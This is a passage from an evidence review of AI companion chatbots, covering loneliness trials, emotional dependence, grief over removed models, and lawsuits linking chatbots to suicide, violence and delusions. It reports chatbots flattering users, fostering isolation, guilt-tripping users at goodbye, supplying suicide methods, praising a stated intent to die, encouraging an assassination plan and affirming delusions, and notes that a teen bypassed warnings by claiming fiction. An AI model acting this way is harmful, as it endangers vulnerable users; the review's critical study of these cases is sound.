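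Replika users' Reddit posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had started during a period of loneliness, grief or a breakup. Unless people in the comparison groups were going through something similar, the difference in posts may reflect what led users to the chatbot rather than the effect of using it.

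Older adults in Guangzhou showed the opposite pattern. Of the 427 people aged 60 or over in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, 168 used AI for company. After adjustment for health, household and other circumstances, these users scored about 1.2 points lower than the rest on a three-question loneliness scale, which usually runs from 3 to 9. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few human contacts and 0.7 among those with relatively many. Among the users, though, those more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier.

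This could be because chatbots help isolated older people most, or because the isolated people who take up AI are more outgoing or resourceful than those who don't. A trial with isolated older people could distinguish these explanations. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and became less lonely, but this alone doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause.

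### Whether chatbots replace human contact

An hour with a chatbot reduces human contact if it replaces an hour with a friend rather than an hour of television. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI use reduces human contact. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

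Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 SD), felt better supported, and saw people in person more often. The effect on loneliness is modest. A random member of the two-week group would be less lonely than a random member of the one-day group about 53 times in 100.

Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without AI, some asked relatives for recipes or thought up ideas with colleagues. A chatbot may thus reduce human contact even if nobody treats it as a friend, because it answers small questions that people used to ask each other.

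The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and someone who gives up AI for a fortnight may make a point of seeing friends. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey. According to the abstract, time spent socialising rose significantly, but the average rise in the daily reports was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The gap between the groups did, however, widen over the two weeks. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% described little or no change.

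Two weeks after the trial, the group that had given up AI for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD, although account records no longer showed a significant difference between the groups in ChatGPT use. This result is harder to interpret, because if ChatGPT had been replacing time with other people, one might expect loneliness to return when participants went back to using it. Participants may have kept up the contacts they had made, but Zhao and colleagues cannot confirm this from the follow-up survey.

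Even so, the trial's result is more credible because it is compatible with the French one. Fréget and colleagues increased people's AI use and found that they spent less time with others, while Zhao and colleagues, working in a different country, stopped people's AI use and found that they had more frequent contact with others.

The evidence on companion apps is weaker. *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long study of Character.AI users, found that users who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and that users who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they cannot tell which came first.

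The estimated effect of use on well-being through in-person time was also very small, about −0.02 in standardised units. Use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later, after adjustment for later use and earlier well-being. The most intensive users were less likely to return for the second survey, so the study may provide the least evidence about the people for whom displacement is the greatest concern.

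People's preferences might change before their habits do. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day trial of ChatGPT in which participants read scenarios and said whether they would choose AI and whether they would choose a person. It concludes that emotional support from AI shifts preferences even among people who did not choose to receive it. Answers about scenarios are only indirect evidence of displacement, since people may not act as they said they would.

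### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Product | Length | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatbot built for the study | 15 minutes | A stranger, YouTube or nothing | Fell about as much as with a stranger |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot built for the study | 2 weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Fell only with a fellow student |
| Zhao and colleagues | ChatGPT and other assistants | 2 weeks without AI | 1 day without AI | Fell without AI |
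| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Slightly higher with personal topics |
| Fréget and colleagues | Any AI tool | 4 weeks | Usual habits | Rose |
| Folk and Dunn | Chatbots used socially | 1 year | None assigned | Rose on one question only |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how long they lasted and what they measured. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt minutes after a pleasant chat. Li and colleagues asked about loneliness after two weeks, and found that the chatbot had improved mood without reducing loneliness. Both results can be true, but a company that cites the first as evidence of lasting benefit is claiming more than the experiment can support.

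Results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. A chatbot did better than sitting alone with nothing to do, but worse than a fellow student. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in psychosocial health between warm and cold chatbots, but they didn't compare either with having no chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano's null result, from 155 people, appears to conflict with the French trial of more than 12,000, but the difference in sample size may explain this.

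Other differences remain unexplained. Zhao and colleagues did not find that people who used ChatGPT most each day benefited most from giving it up, as would be expected if time with AI crowds out time with people. The benefit was larger for people who had held an account for longer, perhaps because they had built AI into more of their routines. It is also unclear why companionship use is associated with less loneliness among older adults in Guangzhou but lower well-being among Character.AI users. The two surveys differ in age, culture, product and self-selection.

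The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these trials set out to recruit people who have hardly anyone to talk to. For them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be spending the evening alone. The trials also didn't take a companion app away from people who were already attached to it.

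## Emotional dependence and the loss of a companion

None of the loneliness trials took a companion app away from people who were attached to it, but companies have done so by removing features and replacing models. Many users grieved. Their grief doesn't show that they were dependent, though critics treat it as proof, because people also grieve for things that were good for them. To tell whether users were dependent, we need to know how they felt and behaved while they still had the companion.

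The main trial on dependence used a chatbot that researchers built from an openly available model. The conversation logs come from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, and the studies of losing a companion cover Replika and ChatGPT.

### Attachment, heavy use and dependence

Heavy use means spending a lot of time with a chatbot, and attachment means having an emotional bond with it. Emotional dependence is a continuing want or need for the chatbot that distresses the user or displaces other parts of their life. A programmer who discusses code with ChatGPT for six hours a day is a heavy user but may feel no bond. A widow who enjoys ten minutes with her Replika every evening may be attached without being dependent. A student who repeatedly tries and fails to cut down, and cancels plans with friends to keep chatting, is dependent.

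Heavy use, attachment and dependence are different, but they often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, for example, people who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer also ended up more dependent. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment does not measure how many are dependent.

Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, list more specific signs, including difficulty cutting down, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, continued use despite perceived harm, and putting AI ahead of talking with people. They treat dependence as a matter of degree and set no score at which someone counts as ill. In their survey of 666 Chinese users, people who saw their chatbot as more humanlike scored higher on dependence. Some of this link may come from overlapping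 questions, because the scales for dependence and humanlikeness both partly measured whether users felt understood by the chatbot.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) explains these bonds with attachment theory, which holds that people seek closeness to someone who comforts and protects them, and suffer when that bond breaks. It cites research in which people became attached to chatbots when they were distressed, lacked human company and felt that the replies offered encouragement and security. If so, the most attached users will often have been struggling before they started using a chatbot, so a survey that finds them unhappy doesn't show that the attachment caused their unhappiness.

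### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave each cigarette as much as ever while enjoying it less. In severe addictions, people go on wanting something that gives them little pleasure and damages their health or finances.

Companies that make companion chatbots can easily mistake wanting for liking. If someone opens an app every night, the company may conclude that they enjoy it, but a person who no longer enjoys the conversations and can't stop would produce the same usage figures. Ratings of single conversations show how much people like a chatbot now, but not whether they will still like it in a month.

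### A trial of warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues tested whether relationship-seeking behaviour makes liking and wanting diverge. This behaviour includes jokes, displays of emotion, claims of life experience, personal disclosures and signs of interest in the user. Here, a "warm" chatbot does more of this and a "cold" one avoids it.

The researchers could have told the model in writing to be warm or cold, but users can override such instructions. In a test with simulated users who asked for a less friendly style, models that relied on instructions fell by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking behaviour. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations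 at one layer:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies, each with one warm and one cold. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector is added. At +1 the chatbot is very warm, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is very cold. When simulated users asked a strongly steered chatbot to change its style, its score moved by less than a quarter of a point.

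For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of five doses, from −1 to +1, a topic (either their emotional and personal life or UK policy), and a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

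The table gives the average difference between warm chatbots (λ above 0) and cold ones (λ below 0), in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
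| Relying on it for advice or wanting to discuss problems with it | +2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

These averages don't show that the gap between warm and cold chatbots narrowed over the month. After the first conversation, participants rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of cold ones rose by 0.19, so the gap narrowed about equally because people tired of the warm chatbots and because they came to like the cold ones more. A developer who trains a model on people's first impressions will overestimate how much they value warmth later.

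Wanting, measured by how sad participants were that their conversations were over, rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with warm chatbots. It rose even though participants felt less connected and understood as the weeks passed. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Some of it may have been regret that an enjoyable study was ending, although that would not explain the difference between warm and cold chatbots.

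The sadness was also mild. Average scores for sadness, reliance and feeling understood were all between 42 and 50, on a scale where higher numbers meant stronger agreement, so the average participant did not quite agree that they were sad to stop.

Because people don't always report their feelings accurately, Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, they announced that the servers would shut down and let participants leave at once or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to the chatbot. After a month of conversations, 44% stayed, compared with 28% after a single session. But warm chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. They may have been curious about how such a formal chatbot would respond. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about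 it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

### Why the warmest chatbot was not the most attaching

Liking and attachment peaked at a moderate dose of about +0.5. Participants were less drawn to the warmest chatbot, perhaps because its emotional displays and claims of human experience seemed fake or unsettling. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased. The median model from 2025 behaved like their own chatbot at a dose of about +0.3, close to the peak. A regulator who looked only for extreme displays of affection could miss the products that users are most likely to become attached to.

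Sycophancy, as well as warmth, may have contributed to these effects. When Kirk and colleagues tested the model for sycophancy, its score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but the warm chatbots probably also agreed with people more. If participants became attached partly because the chatbot flattered them, a warm chatbot that sometimes disagreed might have had weaker effects.

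Participants whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations saw it as slightly more of a friend and thought AI was slightly more conscious, but they liked the chatbot no better. People also tended to think that warm chatbots remembered them, even when the chatbots did not.

### Effects on health and on beliefs about AI

Warm chatbots put people in a slightly better mood than cold ones right after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of anxiety, depression and well-being) or social health (a combined measure of loneliness and contact with others).

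The topic made a small difference. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.09 SD worse than people who discussed politics (0.06 SD in another version of the paper). The emotional conversations did not necessarily harm them, because they ended up about the same as the single-session group, while people who discussed politics ended up 0.16 SD better off than that group. Perhaps debating public policy every day did people some good that talking about their problems did not. Kirk and colleagues call this an opportunity cost, meaning that people missed a benefit they could have had from spending the time differently.

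But the single-session group was not randomly assigned, and its members may have used other chatbots during the month. The trial also had no group that avoided AI altogether. It therefore provides strong evidence on how warmth and topic matter, but weak evidence on whether using a chatbot for a month is better or worse than not using one. The French trial by Fréget and colleagues provides better evidence on that question.

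Warmth changed people's beliefs about AI more than it changed their health. Warm chatbots made participants noticeably more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend and to think that AI was conscious, though on average they still saw it as more of a tool, and most still doubted that AI was conscious. A single session had no such effect on their beliefs about consciousness a month later. These beliefs could matter for dependence, because someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings may be reluctant to leave it. Laestadius (2022), *Too human and not human enough*, reports that some Replika users who became dependent believed that their Replika needed them. Some companion apps exploit this concern by making users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

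### How many people showed a pattern of dependence

Kirk and colleagues looked for dependence in individuals by tracking whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell. They measured liking by combining ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by a weekly rating of how sad the person felt that the conversations were over.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
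| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers call the combination of rising wanting and falling liking a dependency profile, and 23.4% of participants fit it. This does not show that they became dependent. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 42.5%, so about 29% would have shown both by chance if the two changes were unrelated. The profile also depends on the direction of change, so a person whose sadness rose from very low to low could fit it. It is not a diagnosis, and the researchers did not check whether these people had trouble stopping or neglected other parts of their lives.

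The more informative figure is the difference between the groups. Kirk and colleagues calculated a number needed to harm of 20 for warm compared with cold chatbots, from an odds ratio of 1.32. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. The paper does not print the rate in each group, but these two figures imply about 21% with cold chatbots and 26% with warm ones:

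1. With cold chatbots, the odds are 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266.
2. With warm chatbots, they are 1.32 times as high, or 0.351.
3. Odds of 0.351 correspond to a rate of 0.351 ÷ 1.351 = 26.0%.
4. The difference is 5 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.05 is 20.

For every 20 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed the profile. In another version of the paper, the figure is 23 people. About a fifth of those who used a cold chatbot also showed the profile, so most of the warm chatbot users who showed it would have done so anyway.

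When Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot to people who discussed politics with a cold one, the number needed to harm fell to 12, a difference of about 8 percentage points (roughly 18% against 26%). This is closer to comparing AI used as a companion with AI used as a tool.

The effects of warmth and emotional topics seem simply to add up, although Kirk and colleagues say that the effect "strengthens considerably" when people have both exposures. The number needed to harm was 28 for emotional topics alone. Adding that one in 28 to the one in 20 for warmth gives 8.6 percentage points, or a number needed to harm of just under 12. There is no sign that warmth is especially risky in emotional conversations.

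Heavy users of AI scored 11 points higher on sadness at the end of the week than people who had rarely or never used it, and 20 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. People with poorer social health at the start found the chatbot less engaging but were more interested in AI companionship later. In 104 tests, Kirk and colleagues found no group that responded significantly more than others to the combination of warmth and emotional topics, though they describe heavy users and people with poorer social health as more susceptible. Heavy users may feel more positive about any chatbot, so the trial doesn't show who is most at risk from a warm one.

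### Dependence in everyday conversations

*From Reliance to Overreliance* is more useful for understanding what dependence looks like in a relationship that people chose for themselves, which a trial with 10-minute sessions cannot show. The researchers read 114 conversation histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, after excluding those that consisted only of fictional role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and separately for 35 kinds of harm connected to the relationship.

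They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the histories and at least one harm in 10.5%. The first figure sounds alarming, but it mostly reflects mild behaviours. The most widespread was treating the chatbot as a real companion, for instance by asking about its experiences, which occurred in 58 histories. In 35, people shared details of their private lives. The researchers themselves regard neither as harmful in itself. Stronger signs were much rarer:

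| Behaviour | Histories out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treating the chatbot as a real companion | 58 |
| Sharing private life | 35 |
| Depending on the chatbot for comfort | 16 |
| Claiming that only the chatbot could meet a need | 5 |
| Saying they did not need to talk to others | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 |

The behaviours were also concentrated in a few people. About one in ten user messages showed any of them, and five histories accounted for 61% of those messages. We would learn little about these five people from an average across all users.

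Dependence on a chatbot can bring worries like those of an ordinary relationship. One woman, who treated her chatbot Alaric as a romantic partner, felt guilty about not spending enough time with it and missed the poems and flowers it used to send. She worried that it no longer cared whether she came back. She also credited it with keeping her alive, and it had encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. Another user confided in her chatbot about her boyfriend and was sad to be telling an AI, because she felt as though she had no one else.

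It is harder to say whether such behaviour leads to harm. The list of harms included dependence on the chatbot, so it is unsurprising that people who depended on it for comfort often showed that harm. The most common harm was negative emotion, which included frustration at an unhelpful reply. One of the 12 people with a recorded harm had only a brief, awkward conversation in which they turned down a chatbot's offer of friendship.

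The study may also have missed serious problems. Only 63 people's histories had usable dates, and half of those covered about two hours or less. A record that short can't show someone returning compulsively for months, so finding one case doesn't mean the problem is rare.

### When a companion changes or disappears

A companion can change overnight because a company controls it. In early 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play, which many users had made part of a romantic relationship. It later restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit posts from before and after the removal, and also compares them with the reaction when OpenAI replaced its older model with GPT-5 in August 2025.

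Users objected to both changes, but Replika users reacted more as if they had lost someone. Their posts were sadder, contained more language associated with poor mental health, and more often described the companion's personality as completely gone. Among users of either product, those who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show poor mental health and to long for its return. Some of the difference between the two events may therefore arise because Replika users were more likely to have regarded the chatbot as a partner, while many ChatGPT users regarded it as a tool they liked.

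This before-and-after comparison avoids one weakness of ordinary surveys because users did not choose when the change happened. A sudden rise in distress across the forum is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. The posts are good evidence that the change distressed some users, but they cannot show what proportion of users it distressed, because upset people have more reason to post.

The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion, compared with a pet or a favourite app, brand, car, voice assistant or game character. Users expected to mourn the companion more than anything except the pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by its loss, which suggests that they were thinking of grief and not just annoyance at losing a product. But people often predict their feelings poorly, so these answers are weaker evidence than reactions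 to a real loss.

When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described the shutdown as losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to a study cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance*.

General assistants can cause the same kind of loss. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people, most of them written before the first withdrawal. Coping with model updates and loss was already one of the six main themes in the posts. Many members had not been looking for a partner and had become attached while using a chatbot for something else. Users can therefore grieve for a general assistant's model even if the company never offered them companionship.

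There were good reasons to replace GPT-4o with a less flattering model, since OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to it in 2025. But a change that protects future users can hurt those who are already attached to the old version. Regulators who order a company to remove a feature should expect some distress and plan for it. Users' distress does not prove that removing the feature was wrong or that their relationship with the chatbot was harmful.

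### Whether attachment is harmful in itself

Many users and some researchers object to treating attachment as a problem. People become attached to pets, places and fictional characters, and few would call that a disorder. *From Reliance to Overreliance* warns that labelling a close bond with AI as overreliance can impose one view of how people ought to seek support. This would be especially unfair to people who have few other sources of support. Laestadius also concludes that using Replika doesn't harm everyone, and that harm arises when certain traits of the user and the design combine.

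Users often report benefits. In the community that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, many members said they felt less lonely, had support at any hour and had better mental health. Few reported harm, though some admitted to emotional dependence. But people who had a bad experience may have left, and popular posts in a supportive community are likely to be positive. The researchers also used a language model to classify the posts, and it agreed only moderately with a second model given the same task.

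Survey results can support either side, depending on the questions. Ting Liu, who led the Chinese survey on problematic dependence, also led one on attachment. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 612 users in China and found that more attached people were less lonely, happier and clearer about who they were. Those traits went with more social activity offline. The standardised link with attachment was −0.32 for loneliness and 0.41 for well-being. The researchers interpret the results as attachment leading to a better social life. But they surveyed people only once, and people with good social lives may also bond more easily with chatbots.

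In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots made people more attached without measurably harming or improving their health. This suggests that attachment is not always harmful, at least over a month of short conversations. But even without direct harm, someone who spends three hours a day with a chatbot, rather than ten minutes, gives up substantial time that could have gone to sleep, exercise or friends. To judge whether a patient's attachment is a problem, a clinician will therefore learn more by asking what the patient has given up for the chatbot, and whether they have tried to cut down, than by asking how much they love it.

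## Suicide, violence and delusions

Suicide, violence and delusions are the gravest harms that critics attribute to companion chatbots. They are also the hardest to measure, because they are rare and nobody can ethically run a trial that risks them. Investigators can't interview a user who has died, so they have only a chat log, the family's memories and whatever the two sides present in court. The earliest well-known cases involve companion apps (Replika, Chai and Character.AI), but most of the later lawsuits, and the main estimates of how many users are in crisis, concern ChatGPT, a general assistant.

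News reports of these cases often mix allegations, admitted facts and court findings. An allegation is one side's claim, an admitted fact is one the other side accepts, and a finding is what a judge or jury decides after hearing evidence. Early rulings are easy to mistake for findings. When a US judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge has only assumed for the moment that the plaintiff's account is true and decided that the law would then allow the claim.

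### Deaths that families link to a chatbot

In 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who despaired about climate change and had spent about six weeks confiding in Eliza, a character on the app Chai. His widow shared messages in which the chatbot claimed that he loved it more than his wife and that he and the chatbot would live together in paradise. She believes he would still be alive without the chatbot. Her account and the messages are the main evidence, and no court has tested them.

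Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become romantically and sexually attached to one of its chatbots. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit and that product liability law does not cover services or ideas. The judge rejected the free-speech argument at that stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

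In January 2026, Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google before any jury heard the case, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the settlement is not evidence that the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy, Harrison Dupré reported in October 2026 (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

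Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to their complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to think positively at first, but that from January 2025 it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from telling his mother and helped him draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

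OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had found information elsewhere and had got around warnings by pretending to be writing a character.

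Both accounts could be largely true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still write other things that make a crisis worse, and someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts may be most affected by them. The two sides mainly disagree about what would have happened without ChatGPT, which can't be determined from a chat log alone.

In February 2026 a California judge coordinated the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI, which Matthew Raine had opposed, and paused them all until a new judge could take charge (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs' motion for coordination discusses eight of the suits. Five of those eight claim wrongful death, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits,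 and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the court was still choosing lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The Raines' case was therefore still pending in late 2026, with no finding about what caused Adam's death.

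State governments have also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against the company in two days of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state victory would not necessarily show that ChatGPT caused any particular death, because a state may be able to win by proving only that the company misled the public.

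One of the October complaints concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that helped bring the suit, describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems. It alleges that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering, and says police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If he had no such history, OpenAI could not point to an earlier illness, as it does in the Raines' case. But the lack of a known history is weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused his death than it appears, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2018 that more than half of the people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition.

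Google faces a similar claim about its own general assistant, Gemini. A North Carolina couple allege that their 13-year-old daughter used Gemini on a school-issued laptop, and that it drew her into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

### Violence against other people

The clearest evidence that a companion app encouraged violence comes from a criminal case in England. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion named Sarai, which he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it later encouraged his plan. Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine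 years.

The prosecution put these messages before the court, so there is little doubt that the chatbot encouraged Chail. It is much less clear that this encouragement changed what he did. He had applied for military and police jobs, hoping to get close to the royal family, before he started using Replika that December. The judge found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. Replika's maker was not on trial, and the judge did not have to decide whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the app.

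The American cases are at an earlier stage. The estate of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Its suit, in state court, was the first to link a chatbot to a homicide, Fortune (2025) reports. A second suit over the murder-suicide is in federal court, where OpenAI argued that it was too similar to the state case. The judge let it continue, deciding only that both courts could hear the claims, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

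OpenAI has also asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The parties in a stalking case also dispute what the company knew. A woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day it learned of the situation, but her lawyer accused the company of refusing to act for months. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs. The order was an emergency precaution and did not decide whether ChatGPT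 contributed to the threats.

| Case | What someone alleges about the chatbot | What is admitted or well documented | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man (Chai) | He would be alive without it | His widow shared the messages | No court case |
| Garcia (Character.AI) | It contributed to her son's suicide | He used the app heavily | Settled without a finding |
| Raine (ChatGPT) | It gave harmful information and isolated their son | He discussed suicide with it, and it referred him to help | Pending |
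| Chail (Replika) | It encouraged an attempt to kill the Queen | The messages were evidence in court | Chail convicted; no finding that Replika caused the crime |

### How a conversation could make a crisis worse

In the most widely proposed mechanism, the chatbot reinforces a user's belief by agreeing with it. If someone writes that nobody would miss them, a friend would probably object, but a model trained to give pleasing replies may echo the feeling, leaving the person more hopeless when they write the next message. Diel and colleagues describe a theory in which the chatbot's agreement strengthens the user's belief, the user expresses the stronger belief, and the model bases its next reply on that. The user may feel that someone else has confirmed the belief, when the chatbot is largely repeating the user's own view.

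In an extreme example from the lawsuits, 23-year-old Zane Shamblin indicated to ChatGPT early on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life, and it answered with praise and a farewell, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

Safeguards should interrupt this process. Developers train models to recognise talk of suicide and respond with crisis information, but a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. Thousands of words of intimate chat may therefore influence a reply more than the safety training does. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*, explaining that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, yet give an answer that breaks its own rules after many messages. This admission shows how the product can fail, but not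 why any particular person died.

Isolation also adds to the risk, because relatives, friends and doctors have less chance to notice and step in if someone tells only a chatbot about their plans. The Raines allege that ChatGPT told Adam it understood him better than his family did, and that he talked to them less as he used it more. The French trial by Fréget and colleagues makes the second claim more plausible, since regular personal conversations with AI reduced the time people spent with others. However, depression itself makes people withdraw, so growing isolation in a chat log may be due to the illness rather than the chatbot.

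Memory can carry a dark theme from one day to the next. If the product stores a note that the user feels destined to suffer or has a secret mission, the chatbot may bring the idea up again unprompted. To someone who is becoming delusional, this may look like confirmation. In a motion filed with the coordinated cases, the plaintiffs list memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details" among ChatGPT's defects. But memory could also protect people by letting the chatbot respond more carefully to someone who was suicidal last week.

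These mechanisms could reinforce one another, which may be why the worst transcripts are so long. But nobody has tested the full sequence. Experiments on sycophancy test only the effect of agreement, and they use everyday disagreements rather than delusions or suicidal plans.

### Delusions

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Delusions are a symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. They can also occur in mania, a period of abnormally high mood and energy with very little sleep. Journalists often call cases involving chatbots "AI psychosis", but this is not a recognised diagnosis.

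Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe one of the best-documented cases in *"You're Not Crazy"*. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and assured her she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but three months later the psychosis returned.

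The relapse doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause. Before it, the woman had stopped the antipsychotics and restarted her prescribed stimulants while still using chatbots intensively, and any of these might explain the relapse. She had also been taking the stimulants, and sleeping too little, before the first episode. The logs are good evidence that the chatbot reinforced the delusion, but weaker evidence that the chatbot started it.

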